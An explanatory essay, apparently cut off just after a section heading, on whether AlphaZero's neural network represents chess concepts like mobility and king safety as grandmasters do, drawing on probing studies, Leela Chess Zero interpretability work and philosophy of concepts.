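# Does AlphaZero represent chess positions and use chess concepts as human experts do?

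## How AlphaZero works and what is being asked about it

AlphaZero is a computer program that Google's artificial intelligence laboratory DeepMind introduced in December 2017. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. Its skill depends on a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of numbers, called parameters, that training gradually adjusts. Researchers have since searched that network for the ideas chess players use, such as the safety of a king or the activity of the pieces. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how to interpret the findings.

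Suppose a grandmaster looks at a position in which the two sides have equal forces, remarks that "White's pieces are more active", and recommends a move that opens a line for a White rook. AlphaZero picks the same move. This does not show that anything inside the program resembles the grandmaster's thought about activity, because a program could find the move without using any notion of activity, for instance by trying out a huge number of continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) asked more generally whether the system had learned "anything like a human understanding of chess" without ever seeing a human game.

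The question predates AlphaZero. In 1950 the psychiatrist Eliot Slater replied to the mathematician Claude Shannon's plan for a chess computer. His paper, *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (Slater, 1950), argued that if a human and a machine are to play the same game, each must follow "concepts which have a certain equivalence". This was almost obvious at the time, because a programmer had to write the machine's concepts in by hand, but nobody wrote concepts into AlphaZero that way.

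### From the board to a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. McGrath and colleagues trained the system again for their own study. Their fullest description of the network is in an earlier version of their paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021).

The network receives a position as a stack of 119 planes, which are 8-by-8 grids with one cell per square. Six planes mark where the player to move has pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens and king. At the start of a game, for example, the plane for White's knights holds a 1 in the cells for b1 and g1 and a 0 in the other 62. Six more planes do the same for the opponent, and two record whether the position has occurred before. The program supplies these 14 planes for the current position and the seven before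 it, which makes 112. The remaining seven hold facts about the game as a whole: whose turn it is, how many moves the players have made, which castling moves are still open to each side (four planes), and how long the game has gone without a capture or a pawn move.

This stack then passes through 20 residual blocks. A block takes the list of numbers from the block before it, computes a correction, and adds the correction to the list. In symbols,

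z_l = ReLU(z_(l−1) + g_l(z_(l−1))),

where z_l is the list after block l, g_l is the correction, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each list has 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 entries, or 256 for every square. An entry is an activation, the number that one unit of the network outputs for a given input, and these lists are where researchers look for anything resembling a chess idea.

The correction comes from two convolutions, operations that update each square using only the 3-by-3 patch around it, so information travels one square per convolution. A rook on a1 cannot affect the activations at a8 until after seven convolutions, or three to four blocks. The network therefore needs multiple layers to compute any quantity that depends on long-range pieces.

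After the last block, the network splits into two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each of 4,672 moves (73 kinds of move from each of the 64 squares), and the surrounding program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. The value head forecasts the game's result as a number between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win).

The network could play on its own by taking the most probable move, but AlphaZero normally adds Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the network to guide it as it tries out lines of play. Each trial, or simulation, starts from the current position and follows a path of moves through a growing tree. At every step, the search selects a move by weighing the move's probability from the policy head, how well it has turned out so far, and how seldom earlier simulations have tried it. When the path reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it,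 and the search averages the result into its estimates for the moves that led there. During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for every move, then chooses among moves according to how often it has tried each. In a match, it plays the move it tried most.

Training begins with random parameters, and so with random play. The program plays games against itself and stores each position together with two facts: the search's final distribution over moves, π, and the eventual result of the game, z. It then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss

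l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

where v is the value head's forecast and p the policy head's probabilities. The first term penalises wrong forecasts. The second penalises the policy head for departing from the search's distribution, and the third keeps the parameters small. As the network improves, so does the search that it guides, and the better search supplies better targets for the next round.

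The second term trains the policy head to match the outcome of the search. The search examines many continuations, while the policy head has to match its outcome in one pass, with none to examine. Training thus pushes the network to absorb whatever the search finds by trial. Experiments are needed to determine whether this produces look-ahead, the computing of future moves inside the network itself.

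Silver and colleagues trained the chess version of AlphaZero on 44 million games in nine hours, using thousands of specialised processors. After four hours it outplayed Stockfish, the reigning computer champion, and in a 100-game match the finished program won 28 games and drew the other 72. McGrath and colleagues trained theirs somewhat longer, for a million steps, and saved copies along the way to see when each kind of knowledge appeared. They examined the network with the search switched off because they wanted to capture the intuitive side of play rather than the deep calculation.

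Silver and colleagues give a short list of the chess knowledge that DeepMind built into AlphaZero. The input and output planes match the grid of the board, and their design also draws on the rules. The search uses the full rules to generate legal positions and recognise the end of a game. Very long games count as draws. The typical number of legal moves in chess sets the amount of random noise that encourages exploration, but this number is the same in every position, so it carries no information about which side has more moves. The list does not include piece values, king safety or any measure of activity.

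### Mobility, written in by hand

Mobility roughly measures what a grandmaster means by "active". It is how freely a side's pieces can move, usually scored from the squares they can reach. On an empty board, a rook reaches 14 squares from any position. A knight reaches 8 from the centre and only 2 from a corner, while a queen reaches 27 from the centre and 21 from a corner.

Real positions are more complicated, because pieces block one another. At the start of a game, the rook on a1 can't move, and White has 20 legal moves, 16 with pawns and 4 with knights. If White advances the king's pawn two squares, the bishop, queen and king behind it can move, and White would have 30 moves on the next turn. If White instead pushes the a-pawn one square, the number falls to 19, because the pawn and a knight each lose a move and the rook gains only one. The same pieces are on the board in both cases,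 so mobility depends on how they are all arranged and can't be read from any single square.

In Shannon (1950), *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, mobility appears as one term in a formula for scoring a position:

score = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Δ means White's number minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, three kinds of weakness. M is the number of legal moves open to a side. Each extra move is worth a tenth of a pawn, so the ten moves that White gains by advancing the king's pawn would count as much as an extra pawn. Shannon presented the weights as rough estimates and the formula as an illustration. He also restricted it to quiet positions, because the score is meaningless in the middle of a queen exchange, when one side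 is a queen ahead for a single move.

To check how much mobility matters, Slater counted both sides' legal moves in 78 decisive games by masters. The count rose as the pieces came out and fell as they left the board, and the eventual winner had a growing lead. On his measure of error, guessing results at random scored 89 out of 100, ranking games by mobility at the twentieth move scored 63, and adding material (the total value of each side's pieces) brought the figure to 55. Slater described the predictive efficiency as "rather low". Still, mobility helps to predict results, so a system that learns to forecast them may pick up something like it without being told to. Mobility also correlated at 0.83 with control of space, which players treat as a separate idea, so a researcher who believes they have found mobility in a network may have found a related concept instead.

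Conventional chess programs, or engines, kept to Shannon's plan for decades. Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero beat, searches an enormous number of positions. It evaluates them by adding up hand-written terms for material, pawn structure, king safety, mobility and much else, each multiplied by a weight that its developers tuned partly by hand. Its mobility term depends on the squares that the pieces attack, whereas Shannon counted legal moves. The mobility bonus need not grow evenly with the number of squares. In the code of a later Stockfish version, a copy of which is on Hugging Face, a knight's middle-game bonus runs from −62 with no squares to +37 with eight. Going from one square to two adds 41 points, while going from seven to eight adds 9. Chess players would agree that a trapped knight is a serious problem and that a knight that is already free gains little from one more square.

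Researchers also use these terms to define chess concepts. To test whether AlphaZero's network contains information about mobility, for example, they need a mobility score for each of many thousands of positions, and Stockfish 8 can compute these scores automatically. McGrath and colleagues chose this old version so that they could compare their results with an earlier book-length analysis of AlphaZero's games. Later versions would also be less suitable because they evaluate positions with a neural network. The Stockfish developers trained the one in Stockfish 14 partly on billions of positions that an AlphaZero-style program had evaluated, so its evaluations would be a poor measure of human ideas.

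Even the old Stockfish terms are engineers' simplifications of human concepts. A bishop may attack many squares but have nothing useful to do on any of them, and a grandmaster would hesitate to call it active. McGrath and colleagues concede that no grandmaster's assessment coincides with Stockfish's. So if the network matched Stockfish 8's mobility score perfectly, that score would still differ from what the grandmaster means by an active piece.

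### Encoding, representation and concept

The network receives the exact board as input. Finding that activations deep inside it reveal a White rook on a4 is therefore a weak discovery, because an input plane already holds that fact and the network only had to pass it along. Finding simple totals is also weak evidence, since McGrath and colleagues could recover the number of each side's pieces from every layer, from the raw input, and from untrained networks. Mobility is different because no input plane holds it. It has to be computed from where the pieces stand, how each one moves, and what blocks it.

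The board fixes mobility completely, so anyone who knows the rules can work it out from the input planes. In information-theoretic terms, the input already contains everything about mobility that a later layer could contain, and processing cannot add to it. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an image whose pixels have been scrambled by a reversible rule, so that all the information is still there but nobody can make out the picture. A network can, however, rearrange information so that a simple model can extract it. Researchers test for this by training a probe, a small model that predicts a quantity such as mobility from the network's activations. They usually limit the probe to a weighted sum so that it cannot do the chess calculation itself. Many quantities are easier to recover from the trained network than from the input.

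A successful probe shows that an internal state encodes a concept. A state encodes mobility, for example, if someone can recover mobility from it, whether or not the system uses that information. Tree rings encode a tree's age in this sense, since a forester can find the age by counting them even though the tree itself doesn't use that information.

A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses to stand for that thing. For AlphaZero to represent mobility, part of its activations would have to vary with mobility, and the later computation of moves and forecasts would have to depend on that part because it varies with mobility. Probes cannot establish this. A probe for mobility may be detecting control of space, or some unnamed quantity that usually accompanies both, and the network may ignore all of them. McGrath and colleagues accept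 this limitation and call a high probe score only a proxy. The obvious remedy is to intervene by changing the network's internal activity and observing how its output changes, but they point out that the altered state may be one that no real chess position would ever produce.

The word "concept" causes more confusion than the other two. In philosophy, a concept is a mental ability or representation that a person can apply to many cases and combine with other concepts. A player who has the concept of mobility can judge it in an unfamiliar kind of position. They can also think that a knight with few squares now will have plenty after a trade of pawns, or that the extra activity is not worth the weakened king. McGrath and colleagues use the word much more loosely, for any function that gives each position a number. Their simplest example outputs 1 if the side to move has both its bishops and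 0 otherwise, and Stockfish 8's mobility score is another. By this definition, the total number of pieces on the a-file and e-file is a concept just as mobility is.

A third usage lies between these. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, define a concept as "a unit of knowledge" and look for it as a direction among the network's activations. They require the concept to be useful, meaning that teaching it to another system or a person should help the learner solve a task. This definition includes transfer from one case to another, which the bare function omits, but does not require that whoever has the concept be able to combine it freely with others.

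The claim that AlphaZero has the concept of mobility can be nearly trivial or very strong, depending on what the speaker means by "concept". Part of the dispute about AlphaZero is over the meaning of this word, so people would disagree less if they said which sense they meant. They could still disagree about whether the network's mobility-like activity influences its moves, and whether that activity still tracks mobility in strange positions, which are factual questions under any definition.

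### How experts choose a move

A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so examining every line for three moves by each side would mean looking at roughly a billion positions. Strong human players narrow the choice to a few candidate moves by recognising familiar patterns. Shannon wrote that a master knows hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations, such as the bishop sacrifice on h7 or the stock patterns of checkmate, and uses resemblances to them to direct the analysis towards moves with a better chance of success. Psychologists later used the word chunk for a familiar group of pieces that a trained player perceives and remembers as one unit.

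The player then calculates, though less than outsiders tend to imagine. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed positions to masters and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. In one case that Shannon reports, the master examined 16 variations, which ranged from one to nine moves long, counting each side's move separately, and considered 44 positions in all. World champions sometimes see a forced sequence 15 or 20 moves deep, but they explore very few lines that far. At the end of each line the player has to judge the resulting position without calculating further, using observations like "White's pieces are more active."

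AlphaZero's parts resemble this description. The policy head proposes candidates, the search calculates, and the value head evaluates the position at the end of each line. Silver and colleagues called the search arguably more "human-like" than that of conventional engines, because it examined 80 thousand positions a second where Stockfish examined 70 million. At a minute per move, that is still nearly five million positions, compared with the master's 44. The resemblance also does not answer the question about the grandmaster. DeepMind's engineers chose how to divide the labour, so the division is no evidence of what the network computes when it proposes a move or evaluates a position, which may differ from what a human does at the same step.

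### Why recent studies use Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind published AlphaZero's method but did not release the program. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto had already started an open-source project to reproduce DeepMind's results in Go, and volunteers adapted his code to chess. The result was Leela Chess Zero, or Leela. It learns by AlphaZero's method, with a policy head, a value head, tree search and self-play. Its original input format also follows AlphaZero's, with twelve planes of pieces for the current position and for each of the seven before it. Anyone can download Leela's networks and experiment on them, whereas the two AlphaZero studies by McGrath and Schut both had DeepMind researchers on their teams.

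Leela's early networks used convolutions, as AlphaZero's does, so information spread slowly across the board. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) attributes the program's old trouble with distant pieces to this slow spread. A piece on h8 could affect the activations for a1 only after at least seven steps. The developers switched to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A Leela transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Its attention heads, the components that pass information between squares, can connect any two squares within a single layer. Without search, the best transformer of early 2024 had slightly fewer parameters than the best convolutional network but was 270 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to scoring about 83 per cent against it. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the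 design added more than 100 Elo points to the full engine with search and led to tournament victories over Stockfish.

The separate lists also let researchers tie an activation to a particular square and see which squares exchange information. The developers found that most attention heads in their 2024 network each follow the moves of one kind of piece, linking squares that are a rook's move apart, for example, or a knight's. The network learned this pattern in training. A calculation of mobility would need such links, but one head mistakenly connected f6 to a Black knight on d4, which cannot move there. The developers suspect that the head used a rule of thumb. Another Black knight could reach f6, and d4 is a bishop's move from f6, so the head may have detected a suitable kind of piece and a suitable kind of line without checking that the piece could move along that line. If the network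 computes mobility from these links, the result is an approximation.

Much of the recent work examines one Leela network, which has 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and about 109 million parameters. For *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues adapted it to take only the current position as input, without the seven before it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reuses their adapted version, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies the same network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues also study Leela, breaking its internal computation into simpler components that they can inspect one at a time.

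Leela is related to AlphaZero but differs in its architecture and in one aspect of its training. Jenner and colleagues note that their network learned from search results produced by an earlier Leela network, whereas AlphaZero's network learned from its own search results during training. A finding about where in Leela some quantity appears, or which component carries it, may therefore have no counterpart in AlphaZero. Findings about what this style of training can produce probably transfer better, because both networks learned to predict game outcomes and search results, and neither was given a definition of mobility.

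## The case that the network has learned the experts' concepts

One answer to the question about the grandmaster is that AlphaZero does have the concept of an active piece, because nothing could become that strong without it. On this view, human players discovered mobility and king safety rather than inventing them, and any other strong learner would discover them too. The argument goes roughly like this:

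1. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to memorise the best move in each, so a strong player must group positions by the features that affect who wins.
2. The rules determine which features those are, and the rules are the same for a person and a program.
3. AlphaZero became stronger than any human without seeing a human game, and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play.
4. Researchers can nevertheless recover many human chess concepts from its activations.
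5. The best explanation is that these concepts capture real structure in chess, which people and AlphaZero have both learned.

McGrath and colleagues chose AlphaZero because it learned chess without human data, so it could not have copied human concepts. Researchers had already found human-like ideas in other networks, such as single units in an image classifier that respond to snow or mountain tops. But those networks had learned from human data, often with human labels, and may have absorbed our categories from it. The match between AlphaZero's concepts and ours is also unlikely to be a coincidence, because it covers many concepts and reappeared when the team trained the system a second time.

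Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, rejects a general version of this argument, which he finds widespread among machine-learning researchers. In that version, people use concepts to classify images or write text, so a network that does the same tasks must have developed the same concepts. But a network that tells sweaters from shoes could rely on the shapes that define them, on pleats and laces that people also notice, on a typical texture that people ignore, or on an incidental feature of the photographs, such as the background. The same objection applies to chess. A strong player needs features that predict the winner, but several different sets of features might predict it equally well.

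A network trained on chess is arguably less likely to rely on accidental patterns than one trained on photographs. AlphaZero plays against itself, so if it overvalues some superficial feature, the other side can learn to exploit the mistake, and later training games will correct it. But self-play corrects only the mistakes it exposes, and it doesn't rule out reliable features that no human uses.

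If the argument succeeds, it also bears on how people acquired their concepts. Philosophers call a grouping a natural kind if it exists independently of human goals, as the chemical elements seem to. W. V. Quine believed that humans have an innate sense of similarity that helps them find such kinds. Freiesleben points out that if networks arrive at our concepts without this sense, people may also have acquired them by solving hard prediction problems. Mobility would then be closer to a fact about chess than to a convention among players.

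### How a network could form an abstract idea

The argument needs an account of how a network gets from particular positions to a general idea. Cameron Buckner offers one in *Empiricism without Magic* for deep convolutional networks, such as AlphaZero's. He starts from an old problem for empiricists, the philosophers who hold that knowledge comes from experience. John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this because nobody can picture such a triangle.

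Buckner's solution is to treat a general idea as a region in a space of images rather than as a picture. In a space where every image is a point and similar images are close together, a cat seen from the front may be closer to a dog seen from the front than to the same cat seen from behind. Pose, size and position are "nuisance" variables, which change the image without changing what it shows. They leave the regions for cats and dogs tangled together like two crumpled sheets of paper. Each layer of a network transforms the space a little, and training finds a series of transformations that flattens the sheets and separates them. Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction. Having the general idea of a cat then amounts to having a region of the transformed space where images of cats end up, whatever the cat's pose.

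Chess has the same problem. Advancing the king's pawn two squares and pushing the a-pawn one square lead to positions that differ on only four squares, yet White's pieces are far freer after the king's pawn move. An endgame with two active rooks looks nothing like an opening with two active bishops. A network with a general concept of piece activity would have to represent the first two positions differently and the second two similarly.

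Buckner himself applies the idea to Go rather than chess. Go experts explain their moves with abstractions such as "influence" and "stability", and he credits AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2016, with modelling such abstractions. His evidence is that AlphaGo's networks, with the tree search switched off, won 85 per cent of games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated more than 100,000 games per turn. However, AlphaGo began its training on human games, so it may have learned the players' abstractions by imitation.

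The account also fits AlphaZero only loosely. Buckner attributes the power of these networks to depth, convolution, and pooling, which merges neighbouring activations so that a feature counts the same wherever it appears. AlphaZero's network is deep and convolutional, but it has no pooling and keeps the full 8-by-8 grid through all 20 blocks. That makes sense in chess, where a shift of one square usually matters. A bishop one square to the left is on the other colour and attacks entirely different squares. The general idea that layers can gradually bring together positions that matter in the same way still applies, but the details about images do not.

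Buckner explains how a single system comes to sort things into categories. He does not try to show that networks have concepts in the sense of the logician Gottlob Frege, which would require agreement between different thinkers and objective standards of correctness. His account therefore makes it plausible that AlphaZero groups positions into some general categories, but not that these are the categories a grandmaster uses.

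Researchers also dispute how much AlphaZero learned from experience. DeepMind's researchers described their self-play method as starting from a "tabula rasa", or blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected, and summarised the issue as cognition = f(a, r, k, e), where a stands for algorithms, r for formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. As Marcus reads the empiricists, they set r and k to zero, keep a minimal, and leave the rest to e. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner (2023) replies that hardly any empiricist believed this, since a mind with no structure would learn as little as a slab of stone. He defends a more moderate empiricism, which allows general-purpose built-in structure but no innate theories or concepts. According to the commentary *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), he aims to show that suitably built networks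 can explain a wide range of human and animal faculties.

Built-in structure could also explain the match between the network's representations and human concepts. It could account for a match on material, which is easy to total from the input planes, but hardly for one on king safety or mobility. Matches on those concepts are therefore better evidence that the network has learned what experts know.

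### Having a concept by degrees

The network's match with human concepts is imperfect, so a critic could conclude that the network doesn't have those concepts. One reply is that having a concept comes in degrees. Freiesleben gives the example of a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones, but has still learned the concept of addition to some extent.

Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, turn this into a measure. They were arguing against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that people cannot learn fundamentally new concepts. Let T(c) be the total information needed to specify a concept c, and R(c) the information that a learner must still take from its environment in order to represent c. Then

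degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c).

They illustrate this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. An ordinary word processor can display the book only if someone types all of it, so R is about as large as T and the program possesses almost none of the text. If the program also has 19 unlabelled buttons that each insert one chapter, the user only has to supply the right order, which takes log₂(19!), or about 57 bits, so the program possesses nearly all of the text. Both programs can display the same texts, but they differ in how much information has to come from outside. Possession can also be negative. For example, a person's Newtonian assumptions may make relativity harder to learn than its information content alone would suggest.

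AlphaZero seems to acquire the concept of mobility gradually during training. Someone could work out mobility from an untrained network's activations, but they would have to supply nearly all the chess knowledge themselves. As training proceeds, a simple probe can pick mobility out more easily. McGrath and colleagues say that no particular probe score marks the point at which a concept is definitely present.

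However, R(c) counts what the learner needs to represent the concept, whereas a probe is the researchers' tool. McGrath and colleagues trained their probes for quantities like mobility on 100,000 positions labelled with the right answers. If a probe extracts the information easily, then it is readily available to the researchers, but the network itself might have no way of using it. The graded view also weakens the original claim. If even a plain word processor possesses a tiny fraction of *The Hobbit*, then "AlphaZero has the concept of mobility to some degree" is hardly worth disputing. The defender has to say how much of the concept AlphaZero has, and how that compares with a grandmaster's grasp of it.

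### What AlphaZero learned first

If chess itself determines what a strong player must learn, it might also determine the order in which players learn it. Researchers can investigate this by training AlphaZero again, whereas nobody can rerun human history. In an interview reported in Doggers's *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, Nenad Tomašev, one of McGrath's co-authors, compared the system to a "Petri dish" for this question.

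McGrath and colleagues studied a training run of a million steps, each of which adjusted the network's parameters using 4,096 positions. Material was the first of the Stockfish quantities to help predict the value head's forecasts, at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to help at about 32,000. Human beginners also learn what the pieces are worth before they learn subtler concepts.

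Recognisable openings appeared between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. Before that, the policy head gave White's 20 possible first moves roughly equal probability. Within about 10,000 steps, or one per cent of the training, it then learned that 1 e4, the two-square advance of the king's pawn, was a sensible move. The combined probability of Black's four standard replies (pawns to e5, c5, e6 or c6) soon rose from 20 per cent, the share expected if all 20 replies were equally likely, to 80 per cent. After 1 e4 e5, the network first raised the probability of two good moves, 2 d4 and the knight move 2 Nf3, but dropped 2 d4 almost as quickly. The rest of the training slowly refined these choices.

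The researchers suggest that a good opening gives a tangible advantage only once the player knows enough about the value of pieces. This seems right, and it supports the idea that the game imposes some order on learning. But it would hold for almost any learner. While both sides are still giving away queens, the first move has little effect on the result, so there is little to learn from it. Even a system whose ideas about chess were completely unlike ours would probably learn material first. The exact timing also depends on the training settings. The program replaced the network that generated its training games every 1,000 steps, and the researchers expect that a faster or slower schedule would change when it starts to learn openings.

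### Kramnik's judgement of the games

McGrath and colleagues also asked Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, to describe AlphaZero's learning in his own words. He reviewed games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, with a random sample of 100 games from each pairing, and gave his assessment before seeing the team's other measurements.

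In the games between the versions from 16,000 and 32,000 steps, Kramnik found that the earlier one valued pieces crudely. It misjudged exchanges in complicated positions and lost material, while the later version evaluated material soundly. The 32,000-step and 64,000-step versions differed mainly in king safety. The earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and overestimated its own. By 128,000 steps, the program was much better at predicting which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice from the 64,000-step version, defended well, and won with the extra material.

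This order, material and then king safety, agrees with the measurements, which Kramnik had not yet seen. The agreement is good evidence that the measured changes appeared in AlphaZero's play and were not just oddities of the probes. It is weaker evidence that the network learned the concepts, because material and king safety are the terms grandmasters have for describing any player's improvement. AlphaZero also used search in these games, so the search may have contributed to what Kramnik noticed.

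Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned to find tactics, short sequences that win material or give checkmate, before it learned positional skill, which involves slower and longer-term advantages. To test this, he chose ten sharp opening lines, such as the Najdorf Sicilian, and ten quiet ones, such as the Queen's Gambit Declined, all balanced. Successive versions of AlphaZero played 1,000 games from each set, at about one second per move.

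| Versions | Openings | Later version won | Drawn | Later version lost | Estimated Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 v. 64,000 steps | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 32,000 v. 64,000 steps | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 64,000 v. 128,000 steps | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 64,000 v. 128,000 steps | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The later version gained slightly more in the tactical openings both times, by 22 and 29 Elo points. McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence, but it may be weaker than that. If the games count as independent, the first difference is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 18 points, so chance could easily have produced it. The second is about two and a half times its standard error. But quiet openings also lead to more draws, which lower the stronger side's score even if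 its skill has grown just as much. And if positional skill came later, the gain in quiet openings should eventually exceed the gain in tactical ones, but it had not done so by 128,000 steps, where the matches stop.

Even if Kramnik is right about the order in which AlphaZero learns, the cause may be different in people. The researchers suggest that an early policy head spreads its probability over nearly every move, so the search uses most of its simulations on bad moves and can't look far ahead. AlphaZero can learn positional play only after the policy head has learned to discard those moves. Human beginners don't run 800 simulations per move, so if they learn in a similar order, that would need a different explanation, or at least a more general one.

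### Where AlphaZero's history differs from ours

The same study contains some of the best evidence against the idea that chess has one natural course of development. McGrath and colleagues compared the first moves that AlphaZero favoured during training with those in recorded human games since the fifteenth century. They measured how widely the choices were spread using entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

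where p is the probability of each first move. If White always plays the same move, H is zero. If White chooses at random among all 20 legal moves, H is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits.

AlphaZero started with all the possible first moves and discarded the bad ones during training. The entropy of its first move fell from 4.32 bits to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 in three training runs, which is like narrowing 20 equally likely moves down to seven or eight. Human players instead started with one good move and gradually added others. In games from 1400 to 1800, the entropy was only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone opened with 1 e4. By the end of the twentieth century, it was 1.87 bits for top-level play, equivalent to nearly four equally likely moves.

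Part of this contrast comes from how each history begins. A randomly initialised network has nearly maximal entropy, so its entropy was almost bound to fall. The program also deliberately adds noise to its choices during training, which keeps its final entropy higher than it might otherwise be. The researchers' database contains only 135 human games from before 1800, and the players learned from one another and shared fashions. The comparison also covers only openings, whereas concepts such as mobility matter most in middlegames and endgames. Still, AlphaZero's training clearly did not replay human history. A defender can accept this and claim only that the network reached the same understanding as human experts by a different route.

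Separate training runs also sometimes ended with different opening preferences. After 1 e4 e5 2 Nf3 Nc6 3 Bb5, the Ruy Lopez, Black's traditional reply is 3...a6, which attacks the bishop with a pawn. The main alternative is 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the finished networks gave 3...a6 probabilities of 89.2 and 85.8 per cent, and the other two gave 3...Nf6 probabilities of 92.8 and 88.9 per cent. Each network gave the other reply no more than 8 per cent.

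Human players long considered the Berlin Defence slightly worse for Black, and it became fashionable only after Kramnik used it in his 2000 world championship match against Garry Kasparov. In the training run the researchers followed in detail, AlphaZero came to prefer it soon after mastering the basics. Doggers concludes from the differences between training runs that there is no "unique" good chess player.

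The split between training runs does only limited damage to the convergence argument, because the two replies are about equally good in theory. Two grandmasters can disagree about the Berlin and still share every relevant concept. When the researchers trained the system a second time and repeated their concept measurements, the concepts developed in much the same way. But the split does show that when two options lead to equally good results, nothing in the training forces different runs to choose the same one. Likewise, if two ways of summarising a position inside the network predict the result equally well, different learners may settle on different ones.

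### Forty-four million games

AlphaZero also needed far more experience than any person gets. The version that McGrath and colleagues studied processed about 4.1 billion positions. They drew at most about 30 positions from an average game, so it would have needed roughly 137 million games if it used each position once. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. Even the original version's 44 million games are about 240 times as many.

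Human players need fewer games than AlphaZero partly because they inherit knowledge from earlier players. A coach can tell a child that a knight on the edge of the board is badly placed, advice that draws on five centuries of other people's games, and the child can apply it in the next game. AlphaZero had to learn everything from the results of its own games. Comparing its training with a single human career therefore exaggerates the difference in efficiency, but it does show that AlphaZero and humans acquire their knowledge in different ways.

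Learning differently from human experts need not mean that AlphaZero learns different things. Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that systems from chess programs to language models learn by the same gradual process, making many small adjustments that reduce their prediction errors. In chess, the key step was to treat playing well as a matter of predicting well, which gives the system something to correct itself against. He distinguishes this slow process from its result. A network that learned gradually may still handle a new case quickly and flexibly, so the millions of games AlphaZero played in training don't show that it learned only a mass of habits.

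However, training on tens of millions of games makes it more plausible that the network has learned many local rules that together track mobility in the positions it usually encounters, rather than a general concept of mobility. A child who has seen a few hundred games can't have a separate rule for every type of position and has to generalise, but a network with millions of parameters might not need to. Its mobility score in those usual positions would look the same either way.

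### Does agreement on a quantity mean a shared concept?

The evidence for convergence mostly concerns concepts in a loose sense, meaning quantities that both the network's activations and a grandmaster's judgements track. Two systems can track the same quantity without sharing a concept in the fuller sense. A cashier and a coin-sorting machine assign the same value to nearly every coin, although the machine only measures size and weight and has no concept of money. The machine would therefore accept a worthless disc of the right size and weight, which the cashier would reject.

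The agreement is stronger evidence for some concepts than for others. Any learner that predicts results has to take account of material, because a player who is a queen ahead usually wins. Agreement on material is therefore almost guaranteed, and is only weak evidence that AlphaZero thinks like an expert. Agreement on mobility would be better evidence, except that the network could be tracking a closely related concept instead, such as control of space.

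The network's agreement with human concepts can also be temporary. Stockfish 8 has a term for material imbalance, which adjusts the value of pieces according to what else is on the board. McGrath and colleagues could at first recover this term from the network more and more accurately as training went on, but after about 100,000 steps the accuracy fell in the later layers. The network may have replaced the human formula with something better, or it may have stored the same information in a form that a simple probe can't read. If it replaced the formula, the human concept was a stage on the way to strong play, and AlphaZero didn't need to keep it.

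The researchers also mostly looked for concepts that people already had. Such a search can show that human concepts are in the network, but not what share of the network's knowledge they make up. Freiesleben suspects that humans use only a small share of the concepts that are useful for prediction. Kramnik had a similar impression of AlphaZero, and told Chess.com that some patterns that make little sense to humans are meaningful to it. The convergence argument is compatible with this if it claims only that strong learners share some concepts, but then AlphaZero's strength doesn't imply that it has learned any particular human concept.

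An example from physics gives a reason to be cautious about that inference. Rothschild notes that deep networks do not recover Newton's laws from observing physical systems that obey them, even with extensive data. Newton's laws are as good an example of real structure as any, so if a domain's structure were enough to make a good predictor learn the right concepts, we should expect these networks to learn them.

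Freiesleben's own test for whether a network represents a concept also requires more than encoding. Removing or altering the part of the network that responds to the concept must change how the concept affects the network's predictions. The learning history and the agreement between training runs have almost no bearing on this. A grandmaster who judges that White's pieces are active acts on that judgement, for example by giving up a pawn to keep them active or refusing a trade that would relieve the opponent. Agreement about the number itself cannot establish that AlphaZero does anything comparable.

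## The case that the network has useful signals but no concepts

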